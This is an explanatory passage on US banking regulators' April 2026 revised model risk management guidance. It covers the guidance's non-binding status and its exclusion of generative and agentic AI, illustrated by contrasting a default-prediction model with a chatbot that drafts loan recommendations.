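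US bank supervisors have moved towards less prescriptive rules. Their 2011 guidance treated comparing a model's forecasts with actual outcomes as a core part of checking the model. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that the new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

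The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Other kinds of AI remain covered, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. A model that predicts default from an applicant's income and debts would therefore be covered, while a chatbot that reads the same file and drafts a recommendation would not. The chatbot is harder to check because its recommendation has no single recorded outcome to be compared with, so a bank that uses one has to decide for itself what counts as a correct recommendation and who will check it.
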